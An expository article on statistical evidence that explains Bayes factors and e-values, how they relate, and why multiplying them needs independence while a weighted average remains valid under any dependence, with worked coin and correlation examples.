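# Combining e-values and Bayes factors when their dependence is unknown

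## What are Bayes factors and e-values, and when is one the other?

Bayes factors and e-values both express the strength of evidence as a single number. A Bayes factor is the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. An e-value is the score given to data by a rule whose average score is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. The same number is often both, but when it is only one of the two, the difference matters when combining several such numbers.

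Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and then hears three arguments for it. Taken alone, the arguments should multiply the odds by 3, 4 and 2. If they are independent, the combined factor is 3 × 4 × 2 = 24, which raises the probability to 73%. If all three rest on the same fact, multiplying counts that fact three times. Someone who doesn't know how much the arguments overlap might instead use the average factor, 3, which gives 25%. Which answer is defensible depends on what kind of number each factor is.

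### Odds and factors

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in odds. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, write it as

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid X)}{P(H_0\mid X)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}\times\frac{P(X\mid H_1)}{P(X\mid H_0)}.$$

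Here $X$ is the evidence, $H_0$ is the null hypothesis (the one the evidence counts against) and $H_1$ is the alternative. The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence, the first fraction on the right is the odds before, and the last fraction is the Bayes factor.

A Bayes factor multiplies odds, not probabilities. Assuming that one of the two hypotheses is true, a Bayes factor of 3 takes odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%, to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. Tripling the probability instead would give 30%. The two are easy to confuse when probabilities are small, since tripling the odds takes 1% to 2.9%. But tripling the odds takes 40% to 67%, while tripling the probability gives an impossible 120%.

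### Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors

The formula for a Bayes factor depends on whether each hypothesis is simple or composite. A simple hypothesis, such as "this coin is fair", specifies one probability distribution for the data. A composite hypothesis, such as "this coin lands heads at most half the time", allows more than one.

When both hypotheses are simple, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Take eight tosses of a coin that come up heads seven times, a data set that Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, use as an example. Let the null be a fair coin and the alternative a coin that lands heads three times in four. The ratio is

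$$\frac{(3/4)^7\,(1/4)}{(1/2)^8}=\frac{2187}{256}\approx 8.5.$$

Now suppose the alternative is only that the coin has some unknown bias. This doesn't determine a single probability for the data, so a Bayesian puts a prior distribution on the possible biases and averages the probability of the data over it. With a uniform prior the average is 1/72, and the Bayes factor falls to 256/72, or about 3.6, because the prior gives weight to biases such as 10% heads, under which seven heads in eight would be very unlikely. A composite null also needs a prior. These priors within each hypothesis are separate from the prior odds between the hypotheses, so two people who agree on the data and the prior odds can still disagree about the Bayes factor.

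### The definition of an e-value

An e-variable is a nonnegative quantity $E$, calculated from the data by a rule that one fixes in advance, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E]\le 1\quad\text{for every distribution } P \text{ in the null hypothesis.}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_P$ stands for the expected value, the long-run average if the data come from $P$. The e-value is the number that the e-variable takes on the observed data. The definition only requires an upper bound on the e-variable's expected value that holds for every distribution the null allows. It doesn't involve an alternative hypothesis or a prior.

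A likelihood ratio against a simple null meets the requirement exactly. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of data $x$ under the null and $q(x)$ for their probability under the alternative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\sum_x q(x)=1.$$

The null probabilities cancel, and the alternative's probabilities add up to 1 because they have to. With a single toss of the coin above, heads gives a ratio of 1.5 and tails gives 0.5, and under a fair coin those average to 1. (For continuous data an integral replaces the sum.)

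That calculation uses only the fact that $q$ is a probability distribution. An average of several probability distributions is also a probability distribution, so a Bayes factor against a simple null is an e-variable whatever the prior on the alternative. Both the 3.6 from the uniform prior and the 8.5 are therefore e-values. But the sum runs over all the data that might have been observed, which is one reason to doubt whether a factor that someone simply guesses for an argument is an e-value.

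Conversely, any e-variable $E$ with a positive mean under a simple null $P$ is equal to or smaller than a likelihood ratio. If $P$ has density $p$, then $q(x)=p(x)E(x)/\mathbb{E}_P[E]$ is the density of a new distribution, and because $\mathbb{E}_P[E]$ is at most 1, $E$ never exceeds the likelihood ratio $q/p$. Chugg and colleagues use this construction to show how closely e-values and likelihood ratios are related.

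### Where the two come apart

Against a composite null, most Bayes factors are not e-variables. A single coin toss can show this. Suppose the probability of heads is either 30% or 50% under the null, with equal prior weight on each, and 60% under the alternative. Averaging over the prior gives heads a probability of 40% under the null, so the Bayes factor is 60/40 = 1.5 for heads and 40/60 ≈ 0.67 for tails.

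If the coin's true chance of heads is 30%, this Bayes factor averages 0.92. If it is 50%, the average is 1.08, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value. The mean of the two averages is exactly 1. In general, the expected value of a Bayes factor is 1 when averaged over the prior on the null, but it can exceed 1 for individual members of the null.

The 8% excess grows with the data. Over many tosses of the 50% coin, the average Bayes factor climbs towards 2, the reciprocal of that coin's share of the prior. If the prior had given the 50% coin a weight of only 1%, the average would climb towards 100, even though the null is true. Typical values would still be small, but rare, very large ones would raise the average. The Bayes factor is still correct for a Bayesian who really believes the prior, but someone who does not share that prior has no protection against the excess.

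Changing the prior on the null can restore the protection. If the prior in the example puts all its weight on 50%, the factor becomes 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. Its average is then 1 under the 50% coin and 0.92 under the 30% coin, so it is an e-variable. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) proved in *Safe Testing* that a version of this works very generally. Given any prior on the alternative, one looks for the prior on the null that brings the null's averaged distribution as close as possible to the alternative's. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. If such a closest prior exists, the Bayes factor that uses it is an e-variable, and their theorem supplies a substitute for cases where none exists.

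The drawback is that the prior on the null no longer expresses a belief. It depends on the alternative, and in the coin example it gives the 30% coin no weight. Grünwald and colleagues grant that this may feel "un-Bayesian" but consider it a small drawback for a Bayes factor that non-Bayesians can also accept. Whether it is small probably depends on how the Bayes factor will be used. Anyone who wants to update their own odds needs the prior they believe, but a guarantee that holds even when people disagree about the null requires the prior that depends on the alternative.

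In a few standard problems the conflict does not arise. The best-known is the t-test, which asks whether normally distributed measurements have mean zero when their spread $\sigma$ is unknown. The null is composite, since it contains one distribution for every value of $\sigma$. The usual Bayesian version of the test gives $\sigma$ a prior proportional to $1/\sigma$, called the right Haar prior, and the resulting Bayes factor is an e-variable. This works because the Bayes factor does not change when all the measurements are rescaled, say from metres to feet. Under the null it therefore has the same distribution for every $\sigma$, so its expected value cannot be higher for some values of $\sigma$ than for others. The prior is awkward because its total weight is infinite, so it is not strictly a probability distribution. Bon (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, calls this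 a major hindrance in testing.

### Bets against the null

An e-value can also be read as the payoff of a bet. Grünwald and colleagues imagine a ticket that costs one dollar and pays $E$ dollars once the data are in. Because $E$ averages at most 1 under the null, the buyer should not expect to profit if the null is true. An e-value of 20 means that the bet multiplied its stake by 20 on terms that are fair at best if the null is true, which is a reason to suspect the null. In the one-toss example with a fair coin as the null, the ticket pays 1.50 dollars on heads and 0.50 on tails. Someone who believes the coin is fair should be content to sell the ticket for a dollar, while someone who thinks the coin lands heads three times in four expects it to pay 1.25.

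The same ceiling limits how often a large e-value can turn up by luck. Suppose that under the null $E$ reached 20 or more with a probability above 1/20. Those outcomes alone would contribute more than 20 × 1/20 = 1 to the average, and the remaining outcomes could not pull it back down because $E$ is never negative. So the probability is at most 1/20. For any positive number $c$,

$$P(E\ge c)\le \frac{1}{c},$$

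which is Markov's inequality applied to a quantity with mean at most 1.

The bound is tight for an e-variable that, under the null, equals 20 with probability 1/20 and is otherwise zero. It is loose for more ordinary e-variables, such as the likelihood ratio for one normally distributed measurement when the null and the alternative differ only in the mean. Under the null, this ratio reaches 20 with a probability of at most about 0.7%, however far apart the means are. Ramdas and Wang compare e-values with p-values. A p-value is roughly the probability, under the null, of data at least as extreme as those observed. In a test of whether a normal mean is zero, a p-value of 0.01 requires a result 2.58 standard deviations from zero, while one natural e-variable reaches 100 only at 3.27. E-values are the more demanding measure, and an e-value of 20 is usually stronger evidence than "one in twenty"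 suggests.

Markov's inequality limits how often large values occur when the null is true, but it doesn't give the probability that the null is true after a large value has appeared. For example, a claim with a prior probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. A Bayes factor of 20 in its favor raises the odds to 20 to 99, so the claim is still only about 17% likely.

### Why a small e-value need not support the null

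A Bayes factor can measure evidence for the null as well as against it. A factor of 1/3 moves the odds towards the null as far as a factor of 3 moves them away. E-values do not have this property in general, because their definition sets only an upper limit on their average.

An e-value can be small because it comes from a wasteful bet. The coin's likelihood ratio divided by 10 is still an e-variable, since its average under the null is 0.1, below the limit of 1. Seven heads in eight tosses then give an e-value of 0.85, although the data favour the biased coin by more than eight to one. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a bet that always pays back exactly the stake and so never yields evidence of anything.

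Betting on the wrong alternative can also produce a small likelihood ratio. Ramdas and Wang consider a single measurement with standard deviation 1, where the null puts the mean at 0 and the alternative puts it at 5. A reading of 2 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.08, because the reading is somewhat surprising if the mean is 0 but far more surprising if it is 5. Against an alternative mean of 2, the same reading gives a ratio of 7.4. The ratio of 0.08 is good evidence for a mean of 0 over a mean of 5, but it isn't evidence that the mean is 0.

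Chugg and colleagues count a small e-value in favour of the null only if its reciprocal is an e-variable when the two hypotheses swap roles. Likelihood ratios between simple hypotheses meet this condition, by the same cancellation as before. The alternative must also be a hypothesis that somebody might hold. They illustrate this with file compression. If the null is that a string of bits comes from fair coin flips, then 2 raised to the number of bits that a program such as zip saves is an e-value. Saving ten bits gives 1,024, which is strong evidence that the string is not random. If zip makes the file ten bits longer, the e-value is about 1/1,000, but the rival hypothesis it counts against is an odd distribution implicit in zip's code, which nobody proposed as a hypothesis.

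The e-value guarantee protects against overstating the case against one chosen hypothesis. Someone weighing arguments that raise the odds alongside others that lower them needs a second set of e-variables, with the roles of the hypotheses reversed, to avoid overstating the case against the other hypothesis.

### How large is large?

Harold Jeffreys drew up the usual verbal scale for Bayes factors in the 1961 edition of his *Theory of Probability*. Its boundaries are half-powers of ten. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, use the same scale for e-values as a rule of thumb. The last two columns below convert each band into the posterior probability of the alternative, for prior probabilities of 50% and 1%. These conversions apply when the number is a Bayes factor that the reader accepts.

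| Value | Jeffreys's description of the evidence against the null | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Null supported | Below 50% | Below 1% |
| 1 to 3.16 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 50–76% | 1–3% |
| 3.16 to 10 | Substantial | 76–91% | 3–9% |
| 10 to 31.6 | Strong | 91–97% | 9–24% |
| 31.6 to 100 | Very strong | 97–99% | 24–50% |
| Above 100 | Decisive | Above 99% | Above 50% |

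A sceptic who initially gave the alternative a 1% probability would still be roughly undecided after seeing "decisive" evidence at the bottom of the scale. The first row is unsafe for e-values in general, for the reasons above. Ramdas and Wang add that the scale suits e-values that are likelihood ratios or close relatives of them, but is misleading for all-or-nothing bets. For example, a valid e-variable can equal 10 when a p-value is at most 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A value of 10 would count as strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale, but here it shows only that the p-value was at most 0.1.

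### Where e-values came from

Likelihood ratios are about a century old, so in one sense e-values are too. The general concept appeared several times under other names, and Grünwald and colleagues credit Levin in 1976 and Zhang and co-authors in 2011 with inventing it independently. Sustained work began around 2019. In March of that year Glenn Shafer posted a paper that recommended bets as a way to report scientific results and used the term "betting score" for what is essentially an e-value. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen followed in June, and Vovk and Wang posted the first version of their paper on combining e-values in December.

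The groups used different names for e-values until 2020, when Shafer, Vovk, Grünwald, Ramdas and Wang settled on "e-value" in a video call. They had considered s-value (for "safe"), b-value (for "bet") and m-value (for "martingale", the mathematical term for a fair game). The "e" can stand for expectation or evidence.

Epidemiologists were already using the name "E-value" for a different quantity, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017 for studies that try to infer cause from observational data. It measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both a treatment and an outcome to explain away the apparent link between them. Its average under a null hypothesis has no upper limit, and none of the rules for combining e-values apply to it.

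## When may the factors be multiplied?

Multiplying e-values gives another e-value if the pieces of evidence are independent under the null. For independent quantities, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so for two e-variables

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_1E_2]=\mathbb{E}_P[E_1]\,\mathbb{E}_P[E_2]\le 1.$$

Repeating the step extends the argument to any number of e-variables. If the null is composite, the argument must hold for every distribution $P$ in it. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the example of two laboratories with e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. Neither e-value reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% test, but their product, about 63.5, exceeds it.

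The factors need to be independent only given that the null is true. For example, two tests for the same disease will agree more often than chance across a hospital's patients, because sick people tend to test positive on both. That agreement is harmless. It is a problem if the tests also agree more often than chance among healthy people, for whom the null is true, for instance because both laboratories received the same contaminated blood sample.

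### Results that arrive one after another

The product needs less than full independence. Vovk and Wang call e-variables sequential if each one has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, given the values of the earlier ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_k\mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1}]\le 1\quad\text{for every } k.$$

To see why this is enough, fix the first result and average over the second. Whatever $E_1$ turned out to be, the second factor averages at most 1, so

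$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_1E_2]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[E_1\,\mathbb{E}_P[E_2\mid E_1]\big]\le\mathbb{E}_P[E_1]\le 1,$$

and the same step handles a third factor, a fourth and so on.

In betting terms, a gambler stakes one dollar on the first e-variable, then stakes everything on each later one in turn. After $K$ bets the gambler's capital is $E_1E_2\cdots E_K$. The gambler may choose each bet after seeing the earlier results, but if the null is true, no bet is better than fair when it is placed, so the capital is a nonnegative supermartingale. This means that it never falls below zero and that its expected next value, given the results so far, is never higher than its present value.

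A coin example shows how sequential e-values can depend on each other. The null is that the coin is fair. One laboratory tosses it once and reports an e-value of 1.5 for heads or 0.5 for tails. A second laboratory reads that report before planning its own toss. After heads, it bets that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, so another head gives 1.8 and a tail gives 0.2. After tails, it doesn't bet, and its e-value is 1. The product is 2.7 for two heads, 0.3 for heads then tails, and 0.5 if the first toss was tails. With a fair coin, these products have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so their expected value is exactly 1.

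Vovk and Wang describe the general case in the same way, with laboratories reporting in order and each ensuring that its result is a valid e-value given the earlier results. A laboratory can use those results to choose its sample size or its alternative, or to decide whether to run an experiment, provided that it collects fresh data. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 patients that ends with a promising but inconclusive p-value of 0.1, after which the boss pays for 30 more patients. Standard ways of combining p-values fail here because they assume that the second batch would have been collected whatever the first one showed, but the product of two e-values is still valid.

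This freedom ends once the new data are in. Suppose the second laboratory always bets on heads, with a factor of 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, but doesn't report a 0.5 and leaves the first laboratory's number unchanged. Its factor is then effectively 1.5 or 1, which averages 1.25 under a fair coin. The product is therefore no longer an e-value, even though the two tosses are independent.

Learning from earlier data can also make the evidence stronger. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, simulated 500 normal measurements with a true mean of 0.3 and tested the null that the mean is 0. They multiplied one likelihood ratio per measurement and varied how they chose the alternative mean. Using the true mean worked best. For large samples, re-estimating the mean from the earlier measurements before each new one did better than using a fixed, wrong guess of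 0.1 or picking alternatives at random. The fixed and random choices produce independent e-values, while re-estimating produces e-values that are only sequential.

The running product also remains valid under a data-dependent stopping rule. By Ville's inequality, a stronger relative of Markov's, the chance under the null that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Chugg and colleagues point out that a list of e-values can lack this property even if each entry is valid on its own, since someone could stop at whichever entry happened to be largest. If the decision to stop uses more than the earlier e-values, such as the raw data behind them, each new e-value has to be valid given that extra information too.

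### Why no valid rule beats the product when every factor is at least 1

Someone with three independent e-values of 3, 4 and 2 gets 24 by multiplying. Proposition 4.2 of Vovk and Wang's *E-values* rules out a cleverer formula that would turn the same numbers into 30. If $F$ is any merging rule that is valid for independent e-values, then

$$F(e_1,\dots,e_K)\le e_1e_2\cdots e_K\quad\text{whenever every } e_k\ge 1.$$

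The proof tests the rule on all-or-nothing bets. Suppose that $F$ gives more than the product at some point $(e_1,\dots,e_K)$. Let $E_k$ equal $e_k$ with probability $1/e_k$ and 0 otherwise, independently for each $k$. Every $E_k$ has mean 1, so all of them are e-variables. They all pay off together with probability $1/(e_1\cdots e_K)$, and since $F$ is never negative, that one outcome already gives

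$$\mathbb{E}[F(E_1,\dots,E_K)]\ge\frac{F(e_1,\dots,e_K)}{e_1\cdots e_K}>1.$$

So $F$ was not valid. In the example, a rule that gave 30 would have a mean of at least 30/24 = 1.25. The inputs must be at least 1 because $1/e_k$ has to be a probability.

That restriction matters in practice because long lists of e-values nearly always include some below 1. Vovk and Wang call the result very weak. With e-values of 10 and 0.5, the product is 5, but the plain average is 5.25, and a rule chosen in advance to use only the first e-value gives 10.

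Multiplying independent factors can make detection much slower than averaging them when few streams contain an effect. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) reports simulations of how soon a 5% test would detect that at least one of ten independent streams of normal measurements had a mean of 0.5 instead of 0. When all ten had the higher mean, the product needed a median of 2 rounds and the average needed 13. When only one did, the average needed 37 rounds, while the product succeeded within 2,500 rounds in just 8% of runs. On average, each stream with mean 0 lowers the logarithm of the product as fast as a stream with mean 0.5 raises it, so the product tends to shrink unless at least half the streams have the higher mean.

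The product is also volatile. Ramdas and Wang prove that, for independent e-values with mean exactly 1, it has the largest variance under the null of any rule that keeps the mean at exactly 1 for sequential inputs. If twenty tosses of a fair coin are each scored 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, ten heads and ten tails give a product of about 0.06. The expected product is still 1 because rare sequences with many heads give very large products. A single e-value of zero makes the product zero, whatever e-values follow. Other rules valid for independent e-values, including some between the product and the average, are more stable but have less potential for large values.

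### The chain rule for Bayes factors

For someone updating a prior, a valid e-value isn't enough. They need the Bayes factor for all the evidence together, and the rules of probability split it like this:

$$\frac{P(X_1,X_2\mid H_1)}{P(X_1,X_2\mid H_0)}=\frac{P(X_1\mid H_1)}{P(X_1\mid H_0)}\times\frac{P(X_2\mid X_1,H_1)}{P(X_2\mid X_1,H_0)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the ordinary Bayes factor for $X_1$, and the second is the Bayes factor for $X_2$ given $X_1$. Bayes factors can therefore be multiplied whatever the dependence, if each one takes account of the evidence before it. The usual shortcut is to multiply factors that each ignore the other evidence, which is exact if the pieces of evidence are independent under *both* hypotheses, because the conditioning on $X_1$ then drops out of the numerator and the denominator.

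The product of e-values is itself a valid e-value if they are independent under the null, even if they are dependent under the alternative. That dependence can make the product too large or too small as a Bayes factor.

The product of two Bayes factors can be too large. Suppose that half of the patients with a disease have each of two symptoms, but only 5% have both. Among healthy people, each symptom has a frequency of 10%, and the two are independent. Each symptom alone has a Bayes factor of 50/10 = 5 in favour of the disease, so the product for a patient with both is 25. But both symptoms occur together in 5% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, so the joint Bayes factor is only 5. With a prior of 10%, a doctor who used 25 as the Bayes factor would put the chance of disease at 74% when it should be 36%. The 25 is still a valid e-value, because that requires only that the symptoms be independent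 among healthy people.

The opposite error arises when two studies start from the same vague prior. In the previous section's example, eight tosses gave seven heads, the null was a fair coin, and the alternative had a uniform prior on the bias. If two laboratories split these tosses, so that the first sees four heads in four tosses and the second sees three heads in four, their separate Bayes factors against the fair coin are 3.2 and 0.8. The product is 2.56, but the joint Bayes factor is about 3.56. They differ because the two samples are not independent under the alternative. Both depend on the same unknown bias, and the first four heads make a bias towards heads more probable. If the second laboratory started from the first one's posterior, it would report 1.11, which is weak evidence against the fair coin, instead of 0.8, which is weak evidence for it. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.11 gives the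 joint Bayes factor.

Splitting the data into smaller parts makes this worse. If eight laboratories toss once each and all use the uniform prior, each gives heads a probability of one half, so every Bayes factor is 1 and their product is also 1.

Chugg and colleagues note that studies combine correctly if the analyst fixes the priors in advance and updates them after each study. "Objective" priors, which analysts derive from the problem by formal rules, can cause trouble because the rule may depend on the design of the experiment. The prior for the combined study can then differ from the prior for the first study.

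When the null is simple, Bayes factors calculated in order by the chain rule are sequential e-values. The second factor is a likelihood ratio conditional on the first result, so its conditional mean under the null is 1. The product of the factors is therefore both the correct Bayes factor and a valid e-value.

Against a composite null, the product of separate Bayes factors may be neither an e-value nor the joint Bayes factor. For the null made up of a 30% coin and a 50% coin, the Bayes factor for one toss averages 1.08 under the 50% coin. Multiplying such factors as though each toss were the first raises the average to about 5 after twenty tosses, and it keeps growing without limit. The joint Bayes factor's average stays below its upper bound of 2 because the joint calculation updates the weights on the two null coins after each toss.

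### What overlap does to the product

For any two e-variables,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_1E_2]=\mathbb{E}_P[E_1]\,\mathbb{E}_P[E_2]+\operatorname{Cov}_P(E_1,E_2),$$

where the covariance measures how far the two tend to be high or low together. If both have mean exactly 1, the product is an e-variable when the covariance is zero or negative under every distribution in the null, and not otherwise. Pieces of evidence that share data, sources or assumptions usually err in the same direction, which makes the covariance positive.

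The extreme case is counting one piece of evidence twice. Let $E$ be 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so that its mean is 1. Multiplying it by itself gives 100 with probability 0.1, and the mean is now 10. With $K$ copies the product is $10^K$ with probability 0.1, so its mean is

$$0.1\times10^K=10^{K-1}.$$

Suppose an e-variable equals 10 with probability 1/10 when the null is true, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying three copies of it gives 1,000 one time in ten under the null. A valid e-value can reach 1,000 at most one time in a thousand, so this product is not a valid e-value. The product of three independent e-variables with this distribution would reach 1,000 exactly one time in a thousand.

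Even a small risk of duplication can push the product's mean above the limit of 1. Suppose the second report has a 10% chance of being a copy of the first and is otherwise independent. The product then has a mean of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, nearly twice the limit.

More often the pieces overlap without being copies. Let each piece of evidence be a measurement $X_i$ that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under the null, and let

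$$E_i=\exp\!\left(aX_i-\tfrac{a^2}{2}\right),$$

which is the likelihood ratio for a mean of $a$ against a mean of 0. Each $E_i$ has mean 1. Now suppose that the measurements are jointly normal and that every pair has correlation $r$. The product of $K$ such factors depends only on the sum of the measurements, $S$:

$$\prod_{i=1}^K E_i=\exp\!\left(aS-\tfrac{Ka^2}{2}\right).$$

The sum has variance $K+K(K-1)r$, and a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $v$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^{aS}]=e^{a^2v/2}$. The part of the variance that comes from the $K$ separate measurements cancels against $Ka^2/2$, and the correlations leave

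$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^K E_i\Big]=\exp\!\left(\frac{a^2\,r\,K(K-1)}{2}\right).$$

The exponent contains the number of pairs, $K(K-1)/2$, so a correlation that hardly matters for two pieces of evidence can be ruinous for ten. With $a=1$ the formula gives these means, where a valid e-value would have at most 1:

| Pieces of evidence | Pairs | Mean if $r=0.1$ | Mean if $r=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
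| 2 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.35 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.72 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | about 730,000 |

These means overstate how often the product would mislead anyone, because rare, enormous values account for most of them. With five pieces and a correlation of 0.3, the product reaches 20 about 4.9% of the time under the null, just inside the 5% limit for an e-value. It reaches 100 about 1.6% of the time, above the 1% limit. If the five pieces were independent, it would reach 100 about 0.07% of the time, so the correlation makes a false factor of 100 roughly twenty times as common. The product exceeds the limit only at high values because, without correlation, likelihood ratios of this kind produce large products much less often than the limit allows.

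Multiplying Bayes factors from positively correlated pieces of evidence can exaggerate their combined strength. If $K$ pieces have the same correlation $r$ under both hypotheses, the true Bayes factor (the joint likelihood ratio) is the product raised to the power $1/(1+(K-1)r)$. With five pieces and a correlation of 0.3, the power is 1/2.2, so a product of 1,000 corresponds to a true Bayes factor of about 23.

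## Why is a weighted average the only rule that survives any dependence?

The correction in the last example required knowing that every pair of measurements had a correlation of 0.3. Someone who doesn't know how the measurements depend on each other needs a rule that works in every case, from independence to exact copying. A weighted average of the e-values is such a rule if the weights do not depend on the data. Any other rule that works never gives a larger value than some weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1.

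### Why the average works

Let $w_1,\dots,w_K$ be nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For any e-variables and any distribution $P$ in the null,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K w_kE_k\Big]=\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,\mathbb{E}_P[E_k]\le\sum_{k=1}^K w_k=1.$$

The first step is linearity of expectation, which means that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms are dependent. Products don't have this property. If three reports turn out to be copies of one e-value of 10, their average is still 10.

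In betting terms, the average divides one dollar among $K$ tickets. Each ticket is at best fair under the null, so the bundle is too. Links between the tickets change how widely the total payout varies, but not its mean. The bettor can also keep part of the dollar in hand, which puts a weight $\lambda_0$ on the constant 1:

$$M_\lambda(e_1,\dots,e_K)=\lambda_0+\lambda_1e_1+\dots+\lambda_Ke_K,\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=0}^K\lambda_k=1.$$

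Vovk and Wang suggest using a weighted average when several teams analyse the same public dataset and each reports an e-value. The teams' results are certainly dependent, but the form of the dependence may be unknown.

The weights must not depend on how the bets turn out. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and ticket $k$ pays 5 dollars if the number is $k$ and nothing otherwise. Each ticket's payoff is an e-variable with mean 1, and the average of the five is always 1. Someone who waits for the draw and then puts all the weight on the winning ticket always reports 5. Weights may depend on other information, such as the track records of the sources, as long as each e-value still has a mean of at most 1 given that information.

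### When one rule is better than another

Vovk and Wang define a merging rule as a function $F$ that turns $K$ e-values into one nonnegative number and never decreases when an input increases. In this section, a rule is valid if $F(E_1,\dots,E_K)$ is an e-variable for every null hypothesis and all e-variables $E_1,\dots,E_K$, whatever their dependence.

One valid rule *dominates* another if its output is at least as large for all inputs, and strictly dominates it if the output is also larger for some input. A valid rule is *admissible* if no other valid rule strictly dominates it. Vovk and Wang prove that every valid rule is dominated by some admissible rule, so we can consider only admissible rules without loss.

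They also use a weaker comparison, in which $F$ *essentially dominates* $G$ if $F$ is at least as large as $G$ wherever $G$ exceeds 1. This ignores inputs where $G$ is 1 or less, because such values are not evidence against the null.

### No symmetric rule beats the average

A rule is symmetric if the order of its inputs doesn't affect the result. Vovk and Wang prove in Proposition 3.1 that the plain average essentially dominates every valid symmetric rule. They suppose that some rule does better, then construct e-variables for which that rule is not valid.

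Suppose that a symmetric rule $F$ gives 5 for the factors 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0.5, whose average is 4.1. If we write the factors on five cards, shuffle them and lay them in a row, each position is equally likely to hold any of the five numbers, so the expected value at each position is 4.1.

That is too high for an e-variable. To lower it, we keep the row as dealt with probability 1/4.1, or about 24%, and otherwise replace all five numbers with zeros. We make this choice independently of the shuffle, so the expected value at each position becomes 4.1/4.1 = 1, and the numbers at the five positions are e-variables.

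Because $F$ is symmetric, it gives 5 for every order of the cards. When the numbers are all zero, it gives at least 0. Its expected value is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{4.1}\times 5\approx 1.22,$$

which is above the limit of 1, so $F$ is not valid.

For a general list, let $a$ be the larger of the average and 1, and suppose that $F$ gives some $b>a$. If we keep the shuffled row with probability $1/a$ and otherwise replace it with zeros, every position is an e-variable, but $F$ has a mean of at least $b/a>1$. When the average is below 1, $a=1$ and we always keep the row, so every position has a mean below 1, yet $F$ always gives $b>1$.

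The e-variables in this proof are either all zero or a reshuffling of the same five numbers, and real arguments are unlikely to be related like that. But a rule that assumes nothing about dependence has to work for this pattern too. If partial knowledge of the overlap excludes such patterns, better rules exist.

The conclusion is stronger for rules that scale with their inputs. For example, multiplying every factor by 10 multiplies both the geometric mean and the minimum by 10. Whenever such a rule gives a positive output, we can scale the inputs up until the output exceeds 1. By Proposition 3.1, the average is then at least as large, and this remains true when we scale back down. So the average dominates these rules everywhere, including where they give less than 1.

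It does not dominate every symmetric rule. A rule that ignores the evidence and always returns 1 beats the average whenever the average is below 1. Vovk and Wang's Theorem 3.2 covers such cases: for every valid symmetric rule there is a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$F(e_1,\dots,e_K)\le\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{e_1+\dots+e_K}{K}.$$

A symmetric rule is admissible exactly when it equals the right-hand side for some $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is the rule's output when every input is zero. With $\lambda=1/2$, the five factors give 2.55 instead of 4.1, but the result can never fall below 0.5. This could be useful to someone who plans to multiply the result by later, independent evidence, since a zero would make the whole product zero.

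### No rule can exceed the largest input

Asymmetric rules can do better than the average on a particular list. A rule that always returns the first factor is valid, and it gives 10 on the list above. But no valid rule of any kind can give more than 10 there, because

$$F(e_1,\dots,e_K)\le\max(1,e_1,\dots,e_K).$$

To prove this, let $m$ be the largest input. If $m\le 1$, the e-variables could be the constants $e_1,\dots,e_K$, since any nonnegative constant of at most 1 is an e-variable. The output of $F$ is then constant, so it must be at most 1. If $m>1$, let the e-variables jointly equal $e_1,\dots,e_K$ with probability $1/m$, and let them all be zero otherwise. Each has mean $e_k/m\le 1$. The mean of $F$ is at least $F(e_1,\dots,e_K)/m$ and must be at most 1, so $F(e_1,\dots,e_K)$ cannot exceed $m$.

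Under this arrangement, the product of the five factors is 150 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise, so the product rule has a mean of 15, far above the limit of 1.

Twenty weak factors of 3 can never combine to more than 3 without some assumption about dependence, because all twenty might repeat one fact. The average reaches this cap, so another rule could give a higher result only by assuming something about how the factors are related.

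### Every valid rule lies below a weighted average

Theorem 3.2 left open whether an asymmetric rule could beat all the weighted averages. Wang (2025), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, proved that for every valid rule $F$ there are weights $\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_K$ such that $F\le M_\lambda$ for all inputs, and that the admissible rules are exactly the functions $M_\lambda$. Because the weights in this bound are the same for all inputs, a rule cannot gain by giving more weight to whichever factors turn out to be large.

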